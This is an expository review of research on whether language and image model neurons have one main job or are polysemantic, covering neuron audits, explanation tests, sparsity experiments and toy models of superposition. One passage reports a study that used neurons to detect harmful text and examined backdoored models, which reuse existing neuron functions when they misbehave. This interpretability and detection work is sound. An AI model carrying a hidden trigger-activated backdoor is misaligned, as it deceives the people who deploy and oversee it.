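Weak activations are a particular problem in this study. SoLU alone made the models perform worse, so the researchers added a normalization step after it, which scales small signals back up. They came to suspect that the weak activations still carried features spread over many neurons, which raters who saw only strong activations would miss. In a note added after publication, they say they have become more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that looks monosemantic in its strongest activations may not be monosemantic in general. Bricken and colleagues,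 from the same company, later had a person rate examples from the whole range of activations.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activations, and reported that a little over 1,000 explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, met a lower threshold, with an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in their activations.

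Even the best explanations may have overstated how well they matched the neurons' behavior. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether some of the explained neurons fire on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others. The explanations with the highest GPT-4 confidence scores still had high error rates.

The scores were low partly because of the tools available in 2023. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations or when GPT-4 could revise its own using counterexamples. A newer model would presumably explain more of GPT-2's neurons. But the method worked less well on larger models, so the percentage for GPT-2 may not apply to the models people use now.

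### Unexplained neurons and polysemantic neurons

Some of the 65 percent of ordinary neurons that failed the SoLU rating and the 98 percent of GPT-2 neurons without a good explanation may not be polysemantic, so these figures don't measure how common polysemanticity is. As OpenAI acknowledges, an unexplained neuron may represent one unfamiliar concept, and the explainer may also have missed a simple explanation.

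Some neurons that are hard to interpret at first turn out to have a simple function. Olah and colleagues were initially confused by a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that they now call high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which helps identify an object's edge against a blurred background. A rater who spent only two minutes on each neuron would probably have marked them uninterpretable.

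A neuron can also appear to respond to unrelated things when the explanation of it is incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in their test data, yet these titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations. The rest were on section titles, and a slightly broader description covered both.

Raters can also make the opposite mistake. A rater who saw only the top 20 examples for the "Schönhe" neuron would have counted it as explained, since one rule covers 16 of them, exactly the required 80 percent. Yet it is one of the most polysemantic neurons documented. The share of unexplained neurons is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of polysemantic ones.

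The evidence for the cat and car neuron and the phrase neurons nearly meets the definition in the previous section. Estimating how common such neurons are would require equally detailed work on a random sample. Geva and colleagues took a random sample and named the patterns, but didn't ask whether the patterns were related. Elhage and colleagues sampled models of up to 50 billion parameters, but recorded only whether one explanation was enough.

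## The case that most neurons have one main job

The essay that started the 2026 dispute includes an estimate of how common polysemantic neurons are in a current model, Qwen3-32B. Based on audits of the model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, including poles that also have small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and the Goodfire researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against relying too heavily on the estimate, which is there because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

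None of these groups is for poles with two unrelated jobs. If Qwen3-32B has such poles, the audits either classed them as not understood or treated the extra job as an offshoot of the main one.

The percentages also depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts. When Cammarata looked more closely at some small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. This standard is easier to meet than having one main job, because a pole with two related jobs also qualifies. The 97 percent is the sum of the 90 and 7 percent figures. The share also varies with depth and with how jobs are counted, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are one job or two. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

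The audits count each sign of a neuron separately, so the share of whole neurons with one job is probably lower. If the two signs were independent, both would have one main job in 81 percent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and even those neurons could have two jobs, one for each sign.

### Testing explanations on new text

An auditor's judgment that a neuron makes sense is weak evidence on its own, since annotators found patterns in BERT's random directions too. Predicting how a neuron will respond to new text is a harder test. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, describes how Goodfire tried this. One AI agent studied a neuron and wrote a detailed explanation of it. Another agent, which had no access to the neuron's weights or activations, used the explanation to write text that should make the neuron fire. Some of this text activated the neuron more strongly than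 anything the researchers had found in more than ten billion tokens of text.

In a related test, the researchers chose 200 neurons at random. For each one, an agent wrote passages that should activate it and near misses, which were close in meaning but should not activate it. For the explanations that the researchers could evaluate, 76 percent of the intended passages activated the neuron strongly, compared with 11 percent of the near misses.

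This is better evidence than most of the earlier work, because the sample was random and the near misses were hard to tell apart from genuine matches. The explanations clearly contain real information about the neurons, but the test can't show whether a neuron has one job or several. An agent given an explanation that lists three unrelated topics can write good passages about all three. It won't write a passage about a topic the explanation leaves out, so the omission doesn't lower the score. DeepTech深科技 also notes that an explanation can predict many new examples without covering everything the neuron does.

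### The cat and car neuron again

Cammarata, who helped present the cat and car neuron in *Zoom In*, now thinks the researchers misread it. On this new reading, the neuron detects a sharp V shape that opens outward. Cat faces and car fronts have this shape, as do fox faces, some flames, and a fireboat's water jets, and all of these activate the neuron. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

The older visualization contained whiskers and fur, which a V detector shouldn't need. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese report on the essay, gives a possible explanation. Because the network's training images included many cats and dogs, feature visualization can add animal parts that a photograph wouldn't need to activate the neuron. Cammarata's team changed the settings so that the generated pictures activated the neuron more like real images do. The team also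 looked at what suppresses the neuron most, which the earlier work had not used to interpret it.

The V shape is a much better candidate for a single concept than "two shiny round things above an opening". It predicts responses to flames and water jets, which we wouldn't expect from a neuron for cats and cars, and the suppression by round shapes is direct evidence against the other description. It is less clear how the V shape explains the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also listed. Whiskers must also raise the activation at least a little, or feature visualization wouldn't have added them. Whether that response is part of the neuron's job depends on whether we care about images that would never occur as photographs.

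### A cleaner image network

When researchers first studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. 雷峰网 puts the estimate at about 5 percent. Cammarata then trained a network with a more modern architecture, keeping model size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 percent of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata describes this network as the first nontrivial one that feels mostly understood.

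The new network follows the design of ConvNeXt, according to DeepTech深科技, and has residual connections, which InceptionV1 lacks. Like the residual stream in a transformer, these connections let information bypass a layer's neurons. Without them, everything a later layer needs has to pass through the neurons of every earlier layer. This fits Cammarata's explanation that the late layers of InceptionV1 were overflowing because of flaws in the architecture.

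The two networks learned from the same images, so if last-layer neurons are polysemantic much more often in one than in the other, the number of concepts in the data can't by itself force neurons to be polysemantic. The 99 percent figure is harder to apply to language models. An image network's last layer sits next to its output categories, so neurons for recognizable kinds of object are useful there. A language model has to predict the next token in any text and has no such list of categories.

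Cammarata also tried to create polysemantic neurons by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. The ten neurons came to detect broader categories, not arbitrary mixtures, as we would expect if networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things together. 雷峰网 reports that one neuron replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles, and that two others covered the various kinds of circle.

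This is good evidence about curves and circles, but they may be poor test cases. Representing two unrelated concepts with one neuron does the least harm when they rarely occur together. Curves and circles appear in nearly every photograph, so sharing their neurons with other concepts would do more harm. A language model has to represent thousands of people, towns and programming functions that almost never appear in the same sentence, so these would be more likely to share neurons.

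### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues studied a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more systematically. They began with three ways neurons could be useless for interpretation. Individual neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, so that only groups of them could be interpreted. Each neuron might fire strongly on inputs too varied to describe briefly. Or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when and how strongly a neuron fires.

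The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Another small block, the shared expert, processes every token. The remaining experts don't run, so most of the model's neurons are inactive for any given token.

For each token, the chosen experts in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. To find out how many of the rest matter, the researchers kept only the 320 strongest activations in every layer and set the other 3,776, or 92.2 percent, to zero. They left the shared expert alone. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, a fairly small increase.

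For example, a model with a loss of 2 gives the correct next token a typical probability of 13.5 percent. Raising the loss by 2.9 percent lowers that probability to 12.8 percent.

This test is demanding because it removes all the weak activations together. If the researchers had removed them one at a time, each might have looked harmless even if thousands of them mattered together. However, a serious but rare failure can have little effect on average loss. If the loss rose by 10 on one token in a thousand and stayed the same on the others, the average would rise by only 0.01, a small part of the 0.058 in the example.

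The result also leaves open what the strong activations mean. A neuron that fires strongly on both Korean text and HTTP requests, and is silent otherwise, would still be active on exactly those texts after the cut. The cut does give a reason to study strong activations first, as the rest of the paper mostly does.

### Grouping a neuron's firings by circuit

Tigges and colleagues then asked how many different things a neuron does, looking more at its connections than at the topics of the texts. They collected cases in which a neuron fires and traced which earlier neurons had driven each activation and which later neurons used the output. Each trace gave a small circuit around the neuron, which they used to work out what the neuron was contributing. They then clustered similar circuits and called each cluster a mode.

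Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with nearly all of the causal effect. When more than one mode mattered, there were only a few, and the researchers could make sense of them. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A single mode can include two unrelated topics if the neuron affects the same later neurons in the same way for both, as with the *John* neuron, which fires on both password cracking and scripture. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts as a secondary question, so we can't infer from their count of modes how many neurons would fail the input test for polysemanticity. Because they weight modes by causal effect, a neuron can also count as having one main job when it has an unrelated second mode that seldom changes the output.

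The strength of the finding that most neurons have one dominant mode depends on how much neurons differ from a baseline, because clustering always produces clusters, and a researcher who looks at a few of them can usually find a name for each. Tigges and colleagues therefore include baselines that replace a neuron with a random direction. If neurons really have one main job each, a random direction's strong activations should split into many modes, because it mixes the jobs of many neurons. If random directions had about as few modes as neurons, the method would be finding order in anything, and the result would not be evidence about neurons in particular.

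### Predicting and simulating a neuron

To address the last of the three worries, agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then gave the description to another language model, the judge. Using only the description, the judge could distinguish with 95 percent accuracy between passages in which the neuron fires and random text.

Random text is an easy comparison. A judge who believed that the Colorado neuron detects American states would do nearly as well as one who knew it detects Colorado, because few random passages mention any state. Cammarata's near misses are a harder test. The explanations in that test were right about 82 percent of the time, if we average the 76 percent of intended passages that worked and the 89 percent of near misses that correctly failed. The two tests differ in other ways, so the gap between their scores doesn't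 precisely measure how much easier random text is.

A score of 95 percent also means less when the neuron seldom fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 out of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge finds 95 of the 100 passages, but also flags 4,995 in which the neuron is silent, so the neuron fires in fewer than 2 percent of the flagged passages. The description may still be right, but someone searching a large collection of text would need a more exact one.

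The simulation test was stricter. The judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron these estimates could undo. The estimates undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo. For example, if ablating a neuron does 12 units of damage and the best possible simulation would undo 10, the estimates would undo 7.3, or about 61 percent of the total.

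This figure applies only when the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues found that the stronger an activation was, the more precisely they could describe it, so including weak activations would presumably lower the score. The result is still useful because a vague description would make it hard to predict the size of an activation on individual tokens. As in the smaller study, the agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

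None of these tests requires a neuron to have only one job, since a description such as "fires on Colorado and on tornadoes" could score as well as one that names a single concept. The evidence that neurons have one main job comes from the modes, while the prediction tests show that people and models can describe neurons accurately.

### Reading what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap, who worked in a fellowship program at Anthropic, judged neurons by their output. They found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

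A neuron's output vector is a long list of numbers, which the researchers interpreted with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of numbers that records how much each part of a result would change after a tiny change in each part of the input. Here it records how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the model's later processing. This effect depends on the text, so the method averages the table over many token positions to produce a single matrix for each layer. Applying the lens to a neuron's output vector gives tokens that the vector tends to promote, and a researcher can check whether those tokens belong together.

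Besides taking readings, Shone and Dunlap switched neurons off to see whether the predicted effect disappeared, and moved outputs to other layers to see whether the meaning stayed the same. The meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. This answers an old worry that a vector might mean one thing in layer 10 and something else in layer 20, which would make it impossible to compare neurons from different layers.

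The lens's weak point is that it averages over contexts. If a vector promotes a token in half of all contexts and suppresses it equally in the other half, the two effects cancel and the lens shows nothing. A neuron could then add a concept that the researcher doesn't see. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that in practice some positions also contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average. To reduce this problem, they sort the activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each, and mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. Their version also filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did.

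These errors could push the 1 percent in either direction. A missed concept would make a neuron look simpler than it is, and a spurious token could make it seem to add two concepts. Even if neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts, they may not usually add one clear concept, because some outputs may have no readable meaning. Still, the finding would be surprising if output vectors were arbitrary mixtures of unrelated things, and it comes from outside Goodfire, with a different method.

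### More neurons per token in larger models

All of Goodfire's figures for removing weak activations come from one model. A similar experiment by inneratom-ai covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning every neuron can act on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study let each model's loss rise by the same 2.9 percent.

In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to stay within this limit, but more neurons on each token.

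| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

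The share of neurons active on each token fell by less than half between the smallest and largest versions of Gemma 3, although the largest has 36 times as many neurons. Cammarata's account of the image models would lead us to expect a much bigger drop. In that account, a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars in place of one neuron for cars in general. If growth only split broad neurons into narrower ones, a given input would still need about as many active neurons as before, and the share would fall to about one thirty-sixth. Larger models must therefore be doing more things on each token, using more neurons for each thing, or both.

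Neither possibility makes individual neurons polysemantic, since a token could involve 286,000 neurons that each have one job. But nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to find out how a model chose one token, which makes the word "clean" less reassuring. Researchers would still need a way to pick out the neurons that matter for a particular question, or to group them.

Part of the rise may come from how the study sets its limit, which is 2.9 percent of a model's original loss. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so their limit is smaller. It is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. The larger model therefore has to keep more neurons to stay within its limit. This is unlikely to account for a twentyfold rise, but it could matter for Granite, where the number rose by only 40 percent.

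The study also revises the figure for Goodfire's own model. Goodfire kept 7.8 percent of the neurons in the chosen experts, but it also kept every neuron in the shared expert. With those included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons, which implies a shared expert of roughly 500 neurons per layer. But 12 percent was enough when inneratom-ai ranked the shared neurons together with the others and removed the weakest. So the model is somewhat less sparse than it appeared from the original figure, though still sparser than any of the Gemma 3 models.

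### Whether the router makes neurons look clean

Experts may also look more specialized than they are because of the texts they receive. If a router sent only chemistry texts to one expert, all of its neurons would seem to be about chemistry, including any that would respond just as strongly to poetry.

inneratom-ai measured how selective neurons were by checking whether their strongest activations fell on only a few different tokens. Expert neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. The study then replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard program that sorts items by similarity and knows nothing about experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective with these groups. Much of the apparent cleanness in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens beforehand.

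The check doesn't yet cover Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the result may not hold there. That model's router depends much less on which token it is handling, so each expert probably receives a wider mix of tokens. Routing can't explain the audit results for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model with no router.

For a model in use, it may not matter why an expert's neurons each seem to have one job. If the router never sends poetry to the chemistry expert, none of that expert's neurons will ever respond to poetry. The reason matters when an unusual input leads the router to send an expert something it rarely receives.

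### Ordinary text and unusual text

The objection from testingthewaters concerns the purpose of interpretability and focuses on unusual inputs. Researchers want to understand models partly because models do unexpected and sometimes harmful things, which researchers hope to predict. An explanation that works on familiar text is of limited help in predicting them. The post proposes that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do better than we could by reading the prompt.

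Many accurate descriptions of neurons would fail this standard. Knowing that the Colorado neuron is active in a passage about Denver tells a reader nothing new. The description would be more informative if the neuron were active in a passage that didn't mention Colorado, and the model then gave an answer that depended on that activity.

The post suggests testing patterns learned from the prompt by inventing a random decision problem, giving the model recent observations from it, and asking for the next one. Nothing the model memorized in training can help with this task. The post also suggests testing with glitch tokens, which are odd strings that make models behave erratically. If most neurons kept their one main job on such inputs, the case for neurons would be much stronger.

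The text that agents wrote to activate neurons helps a little to answer this, because it isn't limited to what the 10-billion-token collection contains. But the agents wrote it to match a description they already had, so it may not reveal a hidden second job, which would show up on text they had no reason to write.

In their other paper, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. They chose each neuron by looking at the passages that activate it most, its automated description and its J-lens readings, without training on labeled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, although classifiers trained on labeled examples usually did better still. Shone and Dunlap also studied models altered by other training, including some with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off. The altered models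 reused functions that their neurons already had, so a description written for the original model can remain useful after the model has learned to misbehave, at least in the cases they examined.

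## Why a feature might lie along a direction that no neuron follows

Some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as one that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Dictionaries can help only if each of those things also has its own direction, one that combines several neurons. The usual explanation for such directions is superposition. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features can't each have their own neuron, but they can each have a direction nearly at right angles to the others.

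A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two random directions in that space typically have a dot product of about 0.016, positive or negative, so a feature active along one also registers very faintly along the other, an effect researchers call interference.

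### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out when superposition occurs. The input is a list of *n* numbers, *x*, and each number counts as one feature. A feature is active with probability *p*, when it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and is otherwise zero. A matrix *W* compresses the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and the network uses the same matrix in reverse to rebuild the list:

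*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, and *W*ᵀ*W* contains the dot products between all the directions. The bias *b* is a learned constant for each feature. Training minimizes the average of a weighted squared loss,

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²

where *I*ᵢ is the importance the researchers assign to feature *i*. When features were common, the trained networks kept the *m* most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks kept more than *m* of them, along directions that overlapped.

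The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. If the features point in opposite directions, then *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. With no bias, the network rebuilds the values as ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0, it returns 0.6 and 0, which is correct. If *x*₁ is 0.6 and *x*₂ is 0.2, it returns 0.4 and 0, both 0.2 too low.

Errors therefore occur only when both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². Each error then equals the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two squared errors average 1/3 in total, and the expected loss is *p*²/3. Keeping one feature perfectly and always reading the other as zero gives an expected loss of *p*/3, because the dropped feature is active with probability *p* and the square of its value averages 1/3. At *p* = 0.1, sharing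 the dimension gives a loss of 0.0033, and dropping a feature gives 0.033.

This comparison slightly overstates the loss from dropping a feature, because the network could use the bias to output the feature's average value, *p*/2. The loss from dropping would then be *p*/3 − *p*²/4, and sharing would have the lower loss only when *p* is below 4/7. Many features of text are far rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues note that language models store information about people who are probably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

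The ReLU makes sharing worthwhile. Without it, the network in the first example would return 0.6 and −0.6, and the expected loss would be 2*p*/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature. The better choice also depends on the features' importance. If the first feature has importance 1 and the other has a smaller importance *I*, the expected loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6 from sharing and *Ip*/3 from dropping the less important feature. Sharing is therefore better when *p* is below 2*I*/(1 + *I*), which is about 0.18 when *I* is 0.1. In the trained networks, the switch between dropping a feature and sharing a dimension was abrupt, as we would expect if one solution becomes better than the other at a definite point.

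### The pentagon

With five equally important, rare features and two dimensions, the directions form a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while directions further apart have a dot product of −0.81. When only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the ReLU sets the two readings of −0.81 to zero, but the two neighbors still have readings of 0.31 each.

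A negative bias can remove these false readings, but it also shrinks or erases weak signals. With a bias of −0.45 and longer directions to compensate, a feature at 1 would still read as 1 and its neighbors as 0. But a feature at 0.5 would read as only 0.28, and any value below 0.31 would read as 0. The trained networks had a slight negative bias.

Without a bias, the pentagon is only slightly better than two opposite pairs. When features are so rare that two almost never occur together, the pentagon's loss is about 0.318*p*, compared with 0.333*p* for storing four features as two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth. This helps explain why opposite pairs were so common in the larger toy networks. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, each feature took up half a dimension on average over a wide range of rarity. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this tidy geometry is specific to their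 setup.

They also found that features that tended to be active at the same time usually had directions at right angles, while features that were never active together were more likely to interfere. If superposition explains real polysemantic neurons, the things that share a neuron should mostly be ones that rarely occur together, and they need not have anything else in common. The recursive generalization that Cammarata describes should instead produce neurons that respond to chains of similar things, such as "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself". A large random sample of polysemantic neurons could help decide between the two explanations.

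### Toy networks with neurons

No nonlinearity acts separately on each of the compressed numbers in these networks, so they resemble coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore built another toy network with a ReLU in the hidden layer and trained it to compute the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from −1 to 1.

If features don't share neurons, computing the absolute value of each one takes two neurons, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). A network with 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way, but the researchers gave it 100. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were common, but when they were rare enough, some neurons represented several, and the network handled more features than it had neurons, though not perfectly.

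Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight on one feature and small weights on a few others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker ones were mixed. Such a neuron would seem to respond to a single feature if an auditor considered only strong activations, as Cammarata did for the figure of 97 percent. The neurons in Qwen3-32B may not be of this kind, since Cammarata found that their weaker activations were mostly on related things.

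Some of these networks reduced the interference between features that share a neuron by making it fall mostly on one of them. Suppose a neuron has an input weight of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, with output weights of ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct value of 1 to A's output but a false 4 to B's. When B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ to A's. Another neuron strongly suppresses B's output whenever A would cause the false value. A's output is then almost completely protected, and B's output is degraded only when both features are active.

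Elhage and colleagues also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. Sharing a neuron saves computation because a dedicated neuron for a rare feature would be idle most of the time, but an expert that isn't running already uses no computation. Cammarata reports that neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models seem about equally clean. This is some evidence that a shortage of neurons is not the main cause of polysemantic neurons, although the audits did not measure superposition directly.

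### Mixed neurons without a shortage

A neuron can be polysemantic even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The chess and cooking example had three neurons and only two features, with directions at right angles, but the first neuron responded to both topics because the features were rotated away from the neuron axes. Researchers can find such features with the right rotation, without using more directions than neurons. A rotation isn't enough in superposition, because there are more features than neurons.

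Features may also fail to correspond to directions. Hewitt mentions work in which a model arranges the days of the week in a ring. The seven days then occupy only two dimensions, and a neuron along one of those dimensions would respond to several days at different strengths. The ring is still fairly easy to interpret, but some of Hewitt's own results are harder to fit into the toy model, where features always combine by addition. In one experiment, two learned directions each steered a model toward a particular task, but their sum steered it toward an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the directions to have this effect, so the experiment shows that models can process sums in unexpected ways, but not how often they do so with directions that arise naturally.

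The researcher's list of features may also be wrong. Imagine a network that represents library books with four neurons for genres and four for languages. If we count each combination, such as "French fantasy", as a feature, there are 16 features for eight neurons, and every neuron seems mixed because it fires on four of them. Counting genres and languages separately gives eight features, one per neuron. Anthropic calls this way of representing combinations composition and distinguishes it from superposition, partly because the two differ in how a network generalizes to new cases.

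Composition is much harder to interpret when the parts mean nothing by themselves. Ten binary neurons can give 1,024 items a unique code, with each neuron on for half of the items. The neurons would look polysemantic, but the code could represent only one item at a time, so the items would not behave like features that a network can add together. Training probably doesn't produce the most extreme codes like this, because many of them need impossibly precise weights, but a network that has to memorize a lot of unrelated data might still learn something similar.

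Neurons can also come to represent several features by accident, which researchers call incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights start out random, and training may strengthen whichever neuron already responds slightly to a feature. Suppose 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on the same neuron, so about five pairs will share one, even though about 900 neurons have no feature. If the sharing does little harm, training may never undo it. In small experiments on the absolute-value task, networks wide enough to do the task perfectly with one feature per neuron have still learned neurons that respond to several.

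A learned dictionary can't separate every pair of features that happen to share a neuron. If both features lie entirely on that neuron, they have the same direction, so no other direction will separate them. In this case the neuron is polysemantic, but the features don't each have a direction of their own.

### Random directions and rotated axes

If features had no tendency to line up with neurons, random directions should be as easy to interpret as neurons. Early tests on image networks gave conflicting results. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that random combinations of neurons seemed just as interpretable as single neurons. In 2017, Bau and colleagues scored neurons by how well they matched concepts people had labeled in images. They then rotated the layer's axes and scored the new directions the same way. A rotation loses no information, but far fewer of the new directions matched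 a concept.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in methods. Szegedy and colleagues judged directions by looking at the images that activated them most, and people readily find patterns in top examples, as they did with random directions in BERT. Bau and colleagues compared units with labels that people had made in advance, so a vague resemblance among a few images was not enough. Their test is the better evidence, and it suggests that the neuron axes are special in image networks, at least for the labeled concepts.

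Arora and colleagues found that, in language models, circuits built from MLP neurons are as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features, which would be surprising if neurons were no better than random directions. But neither result rules out superposition. In some of the toy networks, the most important features had their own neurons while the others shared neurons, so the neuron directions were special even though the networks represented more features than they had neurons.

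### The car among the dogs

Toy networks show that superposition can occur, but researchers chose the features in those networks and made them rare. The best-known example from a real network is in *Zoom In*, which describes a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that responds specifically to cars, and the next layer spreads its signal over several dog neurons. Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues took this to be superposition. The dog neurons were needed to detect dogs only when the image contained one, so they could also carry information about cars.

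For this to work, a later part of the network has to separate cars from dogs. Suppose two of the neurons have activations (2, 2) for a dog and (2, 0) for a car. A later neuron that subtracted the second activation from the first would get 0 for the dog and 2 for the car. The network could then use the direction (1, −1) as a car feature, although each neuron alone looks like a dog detector.

Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that "nothing reads that combination". On this account, the car signal in the dog neurons came from ordinary generalization and composition, in which neurons respond to a somewhat broader range of things than their main function suggests. It was never hidden there for later use. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one with the right structure.

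If Cammarata is right about the later weights, the circuit is no longer good evidence for superposition, but it doesn't show that other networks, or other parts of this one, lack superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders can split some of the network's polysemantic neurons into more monosemantic parts. This suggests the parts have different directions, but a later layer might not use them separately.

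The evidence from the phrase neurons in Pythia is incomplete in a similar way. The three neurons that together pick out "social security" fit what we would expect under superposition. But the researchers added up the activations themselves. To show that the model uses this information, we would also need to find a part of the model that computes something close to that sum. Until then, the phrase neurons show only that the information lies along a direction that no single neuron follows.

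### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

The toy model with no hidden ReLU resembles the residual stream more than an MLP layer, so evidence for superposition in one may not apply to the other. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that typical transformers have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in their neurons. The claim is about well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything. It contradicts Anthropic's researchers, who in 2023 justified using dictionaries with more entries than neurons by saying that the MLP layer probably represents more features than it has neurons.

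Linsefors worries mainly about noise. One feature adds only about 0.016 of interference along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, but if a thousand features are active, their contributions typically add up to about 0.5. Computing with features stored this way is harder than storing them, because later layers process the errors along with the signal. *Circuits in Superposition 2*, which Linsefors co-wrote, builds a large network that runs many small circuits on shared neurons. Most of its error comes from active circuits leaking into circuits that should be inactive. Once an inactive circuit responds to the leak, it can send false signals to the next layer.

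Evidence from trained toy networks is mixed. One network appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, which seemed to be computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that the network's advantage came from an unintended mixing of the inputs and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a hand-built network that does compute in superposition to recognize valid pairs of first and last names. A network trained on the same task learned part of the same mechanism. The absolute-value networks also learned to share neurons, but they had only one hidden layer, so errors had little chance to accumulate.

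In large models, the noise might show up as weak activations. Both Linsefors's view and superposition fit the finding that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B loses little without them. On Linsefors's view, a neuron doesn't carry several features, so it doesn't need a constant background of weak signals. Under superposition, the weak activations would be interference, which a model should be able to lose without harm.

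Another of Linsefors's reasons is that the residual stream has a greater need for compression. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 442,368 neurons all add their outputs to a stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had only one function, their output vectors could not all be at right angles to one another. Similarly, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even a perfect list of features would leave unwanted connections between them, because features in different layers have to interact through the narrow stream.

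This is a strong argument for superposition in the stream, but the neurons may need it too, even if the stream needs it more. Each MLP layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, three times as many as the stream has dimensions. That is enough if the layer uses 10,000 features, but not if it uses a million. Nobody knows how many it uses, and the number depends on what we count as a feature.

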